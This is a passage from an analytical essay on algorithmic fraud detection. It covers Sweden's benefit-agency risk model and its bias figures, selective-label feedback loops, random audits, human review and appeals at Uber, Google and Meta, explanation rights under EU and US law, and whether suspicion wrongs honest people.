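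The second method was simpler. For *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023), Försäkringskassan took 8,320 randomly chosen applications from 2021 and found errors in 1,678. It classed an error as intentional if the parent had wrongly claimed at least two days. By this rule, 414 of the wrong applications (25%) were intentional, and they accounted for 58% of the wrongly claimed money. Scaled up to the whole benefit, the intentional errors came to SEK 755 million.

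Nobody established whether any of the 414 parents had meant to cheat. A parent who misunderstands a rule about claiming will probably repeat the mistake every day her child has the flu, so two wrong days may come from one misunderstanding. The labelling rule also counts a parent as honest if she knowingly claims for a single day she worked.

The agency calls its explicit assumption a strength compared with the earlier method, and it is right that anyone can now recalculate the estimate with a different assumption. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* does this. If an error had to cover four days instead of two to count as intentional, the share of wrong applications counted as intentional would fall from 25% to 6%. That 6% contains a quarter of the wrong days, so the SEK 755 million would shrink to roughly SEK 330 million. The agency declined to explain why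 it had chosen two days, saying the answer would help people who wanted to commit fraud.

By the two-day rule, 5% of all applications were intentionally wrong. At that rate, the 4.6 million decisions made in a year would include about 230,000 such cases. Lighthouse Reports compared the agency's estimate with the outcomes for actual suspects. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 of them, about 30%, to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 166 ended in convictions and 83 in plea bargains.

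These figures show that "investigated for fraud" would be a poor label. About 70% of the investigated cases never went to the police, and about three quarters of the outcomes that prosecutors reported were neither a conviction nor a plea bargain. The figures do not prove that the estimate is too high, because the agency checks few applications, prosecutors drop cases that they cannot prove, and some of the 1,054 outcomes may concern referrals from other years.

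### What the 2017 data showed

The agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet data on its model. The ISF, which supervises the agency, had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally, and the ISF released the data behind that finding. The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency checked in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and a lottery had selected the other 1,047. The data show whether staff found a mistake, but not whether it was deliberate.

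Lighthouse Reports used the random cases to estimate how many of the 977,730 applicants belonged to each group and how many in each group had made no mistake. The table gives the ratio between the two groups in each row, so 1.7 in the third column means the model flagged error-free women 1.7 times as often as error-free men.

| Groups compared | All flags | Flags on error-free people | Precision |
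|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Income below / above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |
| Without / with a university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |

The agency can partly defend the model with the last column, which shows that staff found a mistake more often when the model flagged someone of foreign background than when it flagged someone of Swedish background. Both columns can be correct, because precision counts only the people who were flagged. A model that flags one group 2.5 times as often will usually flag a larger share of its honest members too, even if its flags on that group are a little more reliable. Lighthouse Reports also found that people of foreign background, people on low incomes and people without degrees made up a larger share of those flagged than of the people in the random sample who had made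 mistakes.

The treatment of women can't be defended this way. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and the flags on them were slightly less reliable.

The model flagged only about 0.5% of applicants, so the risk to any one parent was small. The data are from 2017, and the model may have changed since. They can't be used to look at, say, women of foreign background separately. They also don't show which inputs caused the differences, because the agency kept the inputs secret.

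The agency later wrote a procedure for testing equal treatment. A group fails the first step if its share among the people the model selects is double or half its share in the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. The agency compares a group's share of the flags with its share of the mistakes found only if the group fails the first step. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps and found that the model would have passed. Education was the only characteristic that failed the first step, and it passed the second. The first step would have let the model select nearly four times as many women as men.

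The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that its models were more accurate than random selection, which seems true. In 2017 staff found errors among 64% of the people the profile selected, against 34% of random applications, though they sometimes checked several applications from the same person. The agency also argued, less convincingly, that honest people whom the model wrongly selected suffered no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. But the check comes before that decision, and Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the agency delayed payments while it investigated and that some parents were left without money for essentials. The agency would not explain why it had an equal-treatment procedure if checks harmed nobody.

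IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse article and asked which personal data the agency used and whether it had assessed the effects on privacy. The agency answered in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November for that reason, without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

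In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. An employer's record shows whether a parent was at work on the day she claimed for, whereas the model could only score her on how much she resembled parents who had made mistakes.

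It remains unclear whether the agency treats people equally in its other decisions. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen), recommended that Försäkringskassan and six other authorities regularly examine the risk of ethnic discrimination in their decisions, but it did not test those decisions itself.

### Only checked cases get an answer

Even accurate labels would leave another problem, which researchers call selective labels. The decision-maker learns the true answer only for some cases, and its own earlier decisions determine which. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who can see whether a defendant reoffends only if she releases him on bail. An insurer learns whether a claim was false only if it investigates, and a payment firm learns whether a payment was fraudulent only if it lets the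 payment through.

Suppose a benefit agency serves two districts, North and South, with 10,000 claimants each. In both, 10% of claimants make a mistake. The agency can check 1,000 people, and an old formula sends 900 checks to North and 100 to South. Staff find 90 mistakes in North and 10 in South.

If the next model counts everyone without a recorded mistake as honest, it estimates a rate of 0.9% in North and 0.1% in South, so North looks nine times as risky. If the agency then divides its checks in the same proportion, it sends 900 to North again, and staff again find 90 mistakes there and 10 in South. Every year the new data seem to confirm the old formula, although the two districts are identical. An agency that sent all its checks to the district rated riskier would do even worse, since it would find no mistakes in South and have no way to learn that there were any.

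A more careful model would use only the checked cases. From 90 mistakes in 900 checks in one district and 10 in 100 in South, it would correctly estimate a rate of 10% in both. But with only 100 checks in South, there is about a 6% chance that staff would find five mistakes or fewer there, which would make South look at most half as risky as it is. If the agency stopped checking South for that reason, it would never collect the data that could correct the estimate.

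In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign et al. (2017) proved a similar result for software that decides where to send police patrols. If the software learns from crimes that the patrols discover, it can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Adding crimes that residents report to the data weakens this feedback loop but does not remove it. The paper also shows how to change the software's inputs so that it learns the true rates.

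The same process can exaggerate small real differences. Suppose that 11% of claimants in North and 10% in South make mistakes. Suppose also that the agency starts with 500 checks in each and then divides each year's checks in proportion to the mistakes it found the year before. The ratio of mistakes found in North to those found in South is 1.1 to 1 in the first year and grows by a factor of 1.1 every year after. By the 25th year it is nearly 11 to 1, while the true ratio is still 1.1 to 1. Dividing the mistakes found in each place by the number of checks there would remove this error.

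Newer work on fraud mostly describes the problem. For example, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) notes that investigators' decisions create selective labels. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) tested the problem for insurance, but in simulations and not on real claims. They say the usual practice is to always investigate the highest-scoring claims and never the lowest-scoring ones.

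In one test, a claim has two characteristics, each between 0 and 1, that matter equally for fraud, with a true weight of 1 each. The insurer starts by wrongly guessing weights of 2 and 1, and updates them after each of 1,000 investigations. If it always investigates the claim with the highest score, it always picks one with both characteristics at 1. From such claims it can learn that the weights add up to 2, but not what each weight is. Starting from 2 and 1, the estimates can be calculated to end up at about 1.5 and 0.5, so the insurer would keep overrating the first characteristic however many claims it investigated. Across 50 runs, the estimates did settle on wrong values.

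Revelas and colleagues instead propose choosing claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its score. With this method, the same simulated insurer investigated a variety of claims and learned the true weights. They have not proved that the method always works.

A similar loop can affect a single person. Since late 2016, the Swedish agency has temporarily monitored the later applications of some parents who made an error. Försäkringskassan (2024) defends this focus on individuals on the assumption that someone who cheats once has probably cheated before and is more likely to do so again. That may be true of cheats, but suppose an honest, muddled parent gets one application in five wrong and files four a year, about the average in 2017. If the agency checks all four, it has a 59% chance of finding another error. A parent who makes errors just as often but isn't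 monitored keeps a clean record.

Nobody outside the agency knows whether such loops affected the Swedish model, because the agency refused to say whether it had trained the model on random samples. Honest people may also behave differently when they are under suspicion, which would affect later data in another way.

### Why random control samples work, and what they cost

A random control sample breaks the loop because its cases are chosen for checking at random, so a person's score doesn't affect whether she is included. If the agency in the example chose 200 of its 1,000 checks at random, it would check about 100 people in each district and find about ten mistakes in each. It could use the other 800 checks on the cases the model scored as riskiest and still see that the districts had similar rates of mistakes. The random checks would also turn up kinds of fraud that were missing from the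 model's training data.

When the Swedish agency introduced the profile, it kept some random checks to estimate how common errors were and to improve the profile later. But it cut them from 93,150 in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017, when the profile selected about 95% of the applications that staff checked.

Most people in a random sample of applicants have done nothing wrong. Of 1,013 random applications that the agency checked before payment in 2017, 744 were correct. The agency therefore checked nearly three parents with correct applications for every one whose application was wrong. The profile selected roughly one parent without errors for every two with errors.

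The size of the random sample matters. After the government abolished the absence certificate, there was talk of checking 5% of applications at random, or almost 200,000 a year. At the 2017 error rate, about 145,000 of those would have been correct. The 1,065 random checks in 2017 covered only one application in 3,600 but were enough to show that women made no more mistakes than men. Random selection also spreads the burden evenly, because a low-income parent is no more likely to be selected than a rich one with the same number of applications.

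Insurers would detect less fraud if they chose claims by lottery. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and its model correctly gives one of them a 40% chance of being false and the other nine 5% each. If it always investigates the first, it finds fraud 40% of the time. If it draws in proportion to the scores, as Revelas and colleagues suggest, it picks the first claim only 47% of the time and finds fraud in about 21% of its investigations, so the chance that it investigates an honest person rises from 60% to 79%. Reserving only a small share of investigations for the lottery would reduce the amount of fraud missed, but the insurer would learn more slowly.

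Random checks are impractical for card payments because, at the European fraud rate of 0.015%, a firm would have to check about 670,000 payments to find 100 frauds. It can instead allow a few randomly chosen payments it would otherwise have blocked, and wait to see which lead to chargebacks. Honest customers in that sample have their payments go through, while the firm, the merchant or a cardholder bears the cost of the frauds.

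Random sampling determines which cases get labelled, but it doesn't make the labels correct. The Swedish estimate of SEK 755 million came from a proper random sample of 8,320 applications, yet an honest parent in that sample who had misread the rules when claiming for two days of her child's flu still counted as having broken them on purpose.

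## What happens after a flag: review, refusal, explanation and appeal

An honest person's losses after a flag depend largely on who has to prove what, and on what happens if nobody proves anything. Both change as the consequences escalate from a short delay to a refusal, ban or blacklisting.

### From a delay to a blacklist

The mildest consequence is a delay, often without any explanation. Brazil has unusually clear rules for delays on Pix, its instant payment system. According to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has refused it by then, it goes through without the customer having to do anything. With insurance claims, the burden usually falls on the customer. If no investigator reviews a driver's claim for a dented bumper, she stays unpaid and has to keep ringing the insurer.

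When an insurer demands documents, the claimant has to do more of the work. She must find the receipt, the original photos and perhaps a bank statement, though she may know only that the insurer wants "further information". Honest people often struggle with this because they didn't expect to need the receipt, while someone who planned a false claim has an invoice ready. The demand therefore partly tests how well prepared a claimant is.

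In a special investigation, the insurer may interview the claimant, visit the garage and ask about her finances. Insurance policies usually oblige customers to cooperate. If she finds the questions insulting and stops answering, she can lose her claim even though nobody has shown that she lied.

A claimant has more legal protection when the insurer refuses to pay because of fraud, since in English law an insurer that alleges fraud has to prove it. But she first has to show that she suffered a loss that the policy covers, so the insurer can instead write that she has not substantiated her loss. She then gets nothing, and the insurer does not have to prove fraud because it has not formally accused her of it.

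The Dutch childcare-benefit affair shows the harm that can result when an agency puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the citizen. When the Dutch tax authority suspected fraud, it stopped parents' childcare allowance and asked for proof. Parents who could not document every cost, or had failed to pay a small part of their own share of the childcare costs, often had to repay the whole year's allowance, which for many came to tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority had done the parents "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

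The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose childcare benefit applications for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But most of the damage had other causes. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, and until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld demands that families repay the whole benefit even for small errors. If officials had responded to false flags with a phone call and a correction in proportion to the error, the harm would have been much smaller.

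The tax authority also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom it associated with fraud. Many did not know they were on the list, so they could not clear their names. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the list.

Recent changes to Brazil's rules on fraud markings show what a fairer list might require. Banks there can see fraud markers that other institutions have registered against an account, so one bank's suspicion can affect how another treats a payment. Since September 2025, a bank has also been able to mark its own client's taxpayer number in connection with a fraudulent transaction. It must then reject every Pix transfer to or from that client, except returned payments. New rules in September 2026 defined the marking as a well-founded suspicion of fraud, made the bank responsible for it, and let the client contest it, with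 a decision due within seven days. The marking still lasts five years, so an honest client who doesn't contest it could lose the use of Pix for that long.

### Whether a reviewer corrects the machine

Companies usually answer worries about false flags by saying that a human makes the final decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal tested this answer in April 2023, in a case brought by four Uber drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had told each driver that it had deactivated their account for fraud and would not reactivate it. Three of the messages contained no details of the alleged fraud.

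Uber told the court that software with dozens of rules had raised the suspicions, and that two members of its operational risk team had then made each decision, following protocols that required them to look at other facts as well. A lower court accepted this defence in 2021, but the appeal judges rejected it for three of the drivers. According to Fountain Court Chambers, they found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". One reason, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, was that although Uber said its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand, the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and then deciding on the basis of the conversation.

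The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation. The judges were deciding whether a person had really taken part in the decision, not whether any of the four had cheated. They expected Uber to show that a person had.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over suspensions that no person had reviewed. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that took part in it. Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others over low customer ratings. Drivers can't earn anything while suspended. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, according to a news report carried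 by Euronext, the stock exchange operator. Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

A detour looks the same in the data whether the driver wanted a higher fare or the passenger wanted to stop at a chemist's. The driver could settle the question in one sentence if asked. Uber's drivers depend on their accounts for a living, so they have more to lose than most shoppers. But an insurer that says a human checks every flag is making the same kind of claim as Uber.

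Studies of reviewers who see a score are more encouraging than the Uber case. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, who decide which reports to investigate. The staff saw a risk score for each call, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. They followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had taken the call and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

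*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed advice more readily if it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, but that experiment took place soon after the childcare-benefit affair, when Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The second experiment's result is worrying for fraud work, because a score that relies on where people live or come from may match the reviewer's prejudice.

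Reviewers who don't know why a system flagged someone can't check whether the reason was sound. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials who reviewed high-risk childcare applications received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. An official in that position can assume there must be a reason and search the file until they find one.

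Human review may also lead to wrongful refusals. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani and colleagues simulated the Brazilian system with about 1.1 million accounts and real statistics on payments and recovered money. In one version, the software refused the transfers with the highest suspicion scores and sent the next tier to six analysts. Over 20 days, the software refused 43 legitimate transfers on average, while the analysts refused 361.

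That comparison is unfair to the analysts, because they handled far more cases. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate transfers they review. At that rate, 361 wrong refusals mean that the analysts reviewed about 12,000 legitimate transfers. If the software had refused everything it sent them, it would have refused all 12,000. The 3% has no public source. At 1%, the analysts would have wrongly refused about 120 transfers, and at 10%, about 1,200.

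The simulation is more informative about what happens when there are too few reviewers.

| | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate transfers wrongly refused by the software | 43 | 43 |
| Legitimate transfers wrongly refused by analysts | 361 | 84 |
| Flagged transfers that nobody reviewed in time | 2% | 77% |
| Share of the victims' money lost | 12% | 32% |

With half the review staff, fewer honest customers have a payment refused, because most flagged transfers go through unreviewed, but more fraud victims lose money. If unreviewed payments were held instead, honest customers would have to wait for theirs to go through. An insurer with a backlog of flagged claims also makes honest customers wait, and it has less reason than a bank to hurry, since it keeps the money in the meantime.

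### Bans and appeals

Platforms have to ban people, often without warning. WhatsApp reported that it had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. Giving each account a hearing first would have given the scammers time to find more victims. Most people who complain about moderation would also complain, rightly, if a platform let a known scammer keep operating while it waited for their reply.

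In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. That is a far better record than the insurer's in the worked example, but Meta was removing millions of items a day, so even the lower estimate implies hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily. The estimate covers posts more than accounts, and few of the removals involved fraud. Meta also had some reason to stress its errors, because it published the estimate while announcing looser rules.

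The consequences can be especially serious when the suspicion is child abuse. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill, the reporter who had obtained her Sift file, reported on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a painful infection. A nurse asked for photos for a doctor to review before a video consultation. The father took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them as possible abuse. Google closed the account and reported him. He lost his emails, family photos and phone number. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

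Human reviewers at Google checked the father's photos, and the company told Hill that they had not noticed a rash or redness. They did not have the nurse's message, which would have explained the photos, and his appeal failed. Google had good reason to look for child abuse material. In 2021 it made more than 600,000 reports of such material and disabled about 270,000 accounts. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those accounts belonged to innocent people like him. Even if 99.9% of the closures were correct, about 270 would have been wrong.

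Meta faced similar complaints in 2025. In July, the BBC reported that the company had falsely accused some Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. By then, more than 27,000 people had signed a petition complaining of wrongful bans and useless appeals. The petition doesn't show how many bans were wrong, since some signatories may have deserved theirs and others may never have been banned. Still, if a company restores an account within hours of a journalist's call but not after the customer's own appeal, its appeals process isn't working.

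AI companies now screen their users in similar ways. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI describes monitors that look for suspicious hacking activity and warns that they may affect people who do legitimate security work. Users can verify their identity to get fuller access. This seems a sensible remedy, since it is quick and criminals have reason to avoid it. But honest users still have to clear themselves, and proof of identity doesn't show what they intend to do.

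The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account, and it does not let them leave decisions on complaints to software alone. The Uber and Google cases suggest that this human review will help only if the reviewer looks at something the software did not.

### What a suspected customer can find out

*Huskey v. State Farm* shows how hard it can be to learn whether a suspicion score even exists. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer in December 2022, alleging that its algorithms disproportionately delayed Black customers' claims, according to WGLT's *State Farm accused of covert racial discrimination in claims processing* (2022). A second homeowner joined her the next year. They want to represent Black customers who had to send extra paperwork, dealt with claims handlers three or more times, or waited more than a month.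 These customers could be included even if State Farm paid their claims, so the case concerns the harm suspicion can cause even when the insurer pays.

In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed part of the suit but let the central claim proceed. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reported that she found the homeowners had plausibly connected State Farm's policy with the racial disparities in their statistics. The homeowners still have to prove that the disparities exist and that the software causes them.

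The next stage was meant to establish which tools State Farm used to separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* includes a February 2024 order in which the magistrate judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel it to hand over the material the homeowners had requested. Both sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, and no court has decided whether State Farm treated anyone unfairly.

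Another couple, the Kellys, have since sued State Farm with similar allegations, including that it scrutinized their claims more closely than those of white customers, according to Insurance Business' *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*. The two lawsuits suggest that customers who suspect a biased score have few cheaper ways of finding out, though the second proves no more about the software than the first.

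### Rights to an explanation

European customers have stronger rights on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person speak to a human, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

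Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm could add a reviewer who approves every decision and then claim that its customers have no rights under the article. The finding that Uber's reviews were symbolic matters for this reason.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU closed another loophole in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor of fraud scores could be responsible when a shop or insurer refuses someone based on its score. A shopper might struggle to show that one declined card affected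 her significantly, but a claimant who can't repair her house should find it much easier.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know, in plain terms, which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a formula would not. A company that believes the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

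These rights help only people who know that a system has assessed them. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from tax, benefit and other authorities to produce risk reports on people who might be committing fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that the government kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of examining suspicious cases secret, and had no duty to tell people that it had filed a risk report on them. The government explained little more even to the judges in the SyRI case.

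In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. One reason was that outsiders could not check the system. The court also found that a risk report significantly affects the person it concerns, even though it has no legal effect by itself. It did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the ruling's immediate effects are limited because the judges kept to the circumstances of the case. Still, the finding about risk reports helps answer the common defence that a flag does no harm until a human acts on it.

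Drivers who win in court do not always get an explanation. The Amsterdam judges ordered Uber to give the drivers information about its automated decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In a parallel case, drivers for Uber's competitor Ola asked for the "fraud probability score" the company had assigned them, WageIndicator reports. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the Uber and Ola drivers' requests.

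In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives consumers the right to see their files at companies that compile reports on people for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. If a consumer disputes an entry, the company bears the burden of proof. It normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete whatever it cannot verify.

But the right has two large gaps. The law says that these companies need not disclose "risk scores or predictors" in the file, though separate rules apply to credit scores. The law also does not cover a firm's records of its own dealings with a customer. A shopper could correct a false entry about a return and still not learn her score, and a shop that kept its own list of suspicious customers would not have to show her anything under this law.

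### Whether explanations help fraudsters

Companies and governments defend this secrecy by arguing that an explanation would show fraudsters how to avoid detection. The Dutch government gave this reason for withholding SyRI's methods even from parliament. Uber told the Amsterdam court that drivers could use the information to get around its checks and that competitors could exploit it. As described above, Försäkringskassan gave the same reason for not explaining its two-day rule.

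Explaining a refusal does sometimes help fraudsters. Someone testing a thousand stolen card numbers who learns that a payment failed because it was the third in an hour can limit himself to two. Professional fraudsters have more cards, accounts and patience than honest customers, so they would probably learn more from detailed explanations. Even the kind of explanation the EU court suggested, which describes how different data would have changed the result, is close to instructions for passing the test.

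The harm an explanation does depends on what it reveals. If DUO had published the points its formula gave Dutch students for distance, a vocational student who wanted to register a false address could have chosen an uncle 30 kilometres away over a neighbour around the corner, and cut her score from 94 to 28. DUO therefore had a reason to keep those points secret, but not to hide that vocational students scored higher than university students, because hardly anyone would change schools to cheat on a grant. If DUO had published that difference, somebody might have asked for the justification years before the audit.

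The facts of a case are usually safer to disclose than the rules. If an insurer tells the driver that her photo is dated before her policy began, an honest driver learns what she has to explain. A cheat learns that he should have changed the date, but he could have guessed that. Likewise, if Google had told the father which photos it objected to and accepted the nurse's message as evidence, it would have revealed very little about how its software works. In such cases the gain for honest people seems much larger than the loss, though nobody has measured either.

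A company can also disclose its rules to some people and not others. The Amsterdam judges did not rule out protecting trade secrets, but they found that Uber had not shown why refusing all information was necessary and proportionate to protect them. This puts the burden on the company that wants secrecy. *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* (Rabb, 2026) describes a similar middle course that the Alabama Supreme Court took in August 2026, in a dispute over a roof claim. State Farm has to give the homeowners' lawyers confidential material about how it revises damage estimates, and they may share it with lawyers in similar cases. Everyone who receives it must obey a protective order, which can require them to return or destroy the material when the cases end. Business groups had warned that the information would spread beyond any court's control.

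The Alabama material concerns the size of payments, not suspicion of fraud, but the same arrangement would work for a suspicion score. A regulator could examine the threshold and weights without making them public. Duties to test such systems in advance would also reduce the burden on individuals. Protective orders are of little use to the driver with the dented bumper, who is not going to sue over a late £900 payment. She would be helped far more by a letter naming the photograph the insurer doubted, and by someone there with the authority to accept her answer.

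## Whether suspicion wrongs an honest person

Suppose an investigator phones the driver with the dented bumper, asks about her finances, visits the garage and finds that everything she said was true. The insurer then pays her £900 claim in full, with interest. She has lost an afternoon and some sleep, which anyone would accept are harms. Philosophers disagree about whether the insurer has also done her a dignity harm, meaning the wrong of treating her as a suspect without adequate grounds, apart from any money she lost.

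Much depends on what counts as "adequate". An insurer may think a high enough chance of fraud is adequate. Its critics think the kind of evidence also matters, or how the insurer treats the customer while it is in doubt.

### Acts and resemblances

The simplest criticism is that people should answer only for what they do. If the insurer suspects the driver because she lives in a district with many false claims, she has to answer for what her neighbours did.

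The usual reply is that every judgement of a stranger is statistical. A photo dated before her policy began counts against her only because few honest claimants send such photos, which is also a fact about other people. In the earlier example, the photo and the district each raised the chance that her claim was false from 2% to about 17%. Insurers also set prices based on how similar customers behave. A careful 19-year-old pays more for cover because other 19-year-olds crash, and few people would say that the insurer has accused him.

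The reply defeats the simple criticism, but a puzzle about evidence in law suggests that the photo and the district still differ. In the version the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made famous in the 1970s, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The organisers sue a spectator picked at random. The chance that he climbed the fence is 50.1%, and a civil court normally needs to find only that this is more likely than not, yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If only ten people had paid, the chance would be 99%, and many people would still hesitate to rule against him. They would hesitate less if a witness said they saw him climb the fence, even if such witnesses were right only 80% of the time.

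The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the witness accuses this particular man because of what he did, so her evidence has a causal link to him that the ticket count lacks. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed another test, which asks whether the evidence would have been different if the man had paid. The witness would probably not have accused him, but the ticket count would have been almost the same. They thought courts should care about this because of incentives. If a ticket count were enough to make every spectator liable, buying a ticket would not protect anyone, so people would have less reason to buy one.

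By either test, the photo is like the witness and the district is like the ticket count. Someone who thinks only the probability matters has to treat the two 17% suspicions alike, but someone who sides with the spectator can say that only the photo gives the insurer a reason to suspect this driver in particular.

This disagreement matters more for refusals when the system is precise. At the 25% precision of the worked example, an insurer that refused every flagged claim would be wrong three times out of four, which nobody defends. But an estimated 91% of the shoppers Meituan flagged for their links to others were fraudsters. If Meituan had blocked them all, it would have acted like a court that found against every spectator at a rodeo because nine in ten had climbed the fence instead of paying. In fact, Meituan blocked people only for how much and how often they bought.

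The gatecrasher puzzle gives much weaker support to the idea that checking someone wrongs them than to the idea that penalising them does. The organisers would not wrong the spectators by asking to see their tickets. But an insurer usually holds back the money while it checks a claim, so the claimant is mildly penalised on evidence that would be the same if she were honest. The insurer could avoid most of this by paying the undisputed part of the claim at once.

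### Trust between strangers

A criminal court must presume that the defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. The legal philosopher Antony Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, argues that similar presumptions apply outside the trial. Citizens owe each other modest trust until a person's own conduct shows that he does not deserve it. Duff says he would feel insulted if he asked a passer-by for directions and the man took up a defensive posture or produced a weapon, because the man would be assuming the worst "without any basis in my conduct". The man does not have to know that Duff is trustworthy, but he should not assume the opposite.

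In Duff's view, suspects and defendants lose some trust, but only until a verdict or a decision to drop the case. He rejects the idea of a "continuing suspect", someone officials still treat with suspicion after an acquittal because he has not proved his innocence. The fraud marking that a Brazilian bank can place on a client's taxpayer number comes close to that status. It lasts five years, and no court has to hear the case first.

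Insurers can still find some support in Duff, who limits his argument to how citizens treat each other, and how the state treats them, in relation to the criminal law. He allows people dealing with each other as merchants or bankers to ask for assurances of trustworthiness, because such dealings expose them to harm. In a chapter on who must uphold the presumption of innocence, Coleman argues that private bodies have more limited duties than public authorities, since the presumption belongs to criminal justice. Ulväng, replying to Duff, is sympathetic to civic trust but doubts that it is a broader presumption of innocence.

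The argument therefore applies most directly to benefit agencies, which act for the state and can refer people for prosecution. It applies more weakly to insurers and shops, though Duff's treatment of people with criminal records suggests that companies face limits too. He thinks it wrong for shopkeepers to refuse to serve a man because of a crime he has already been punished for, since shopping is part of ordinary civic life. He is more willing to let the state withhold a licence to own a gun or practise medicine. If that is right, a bank that closes an honest customer's only account does something worse than a platform that refuses to rent him a house for Halloween.

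### Checking everyone

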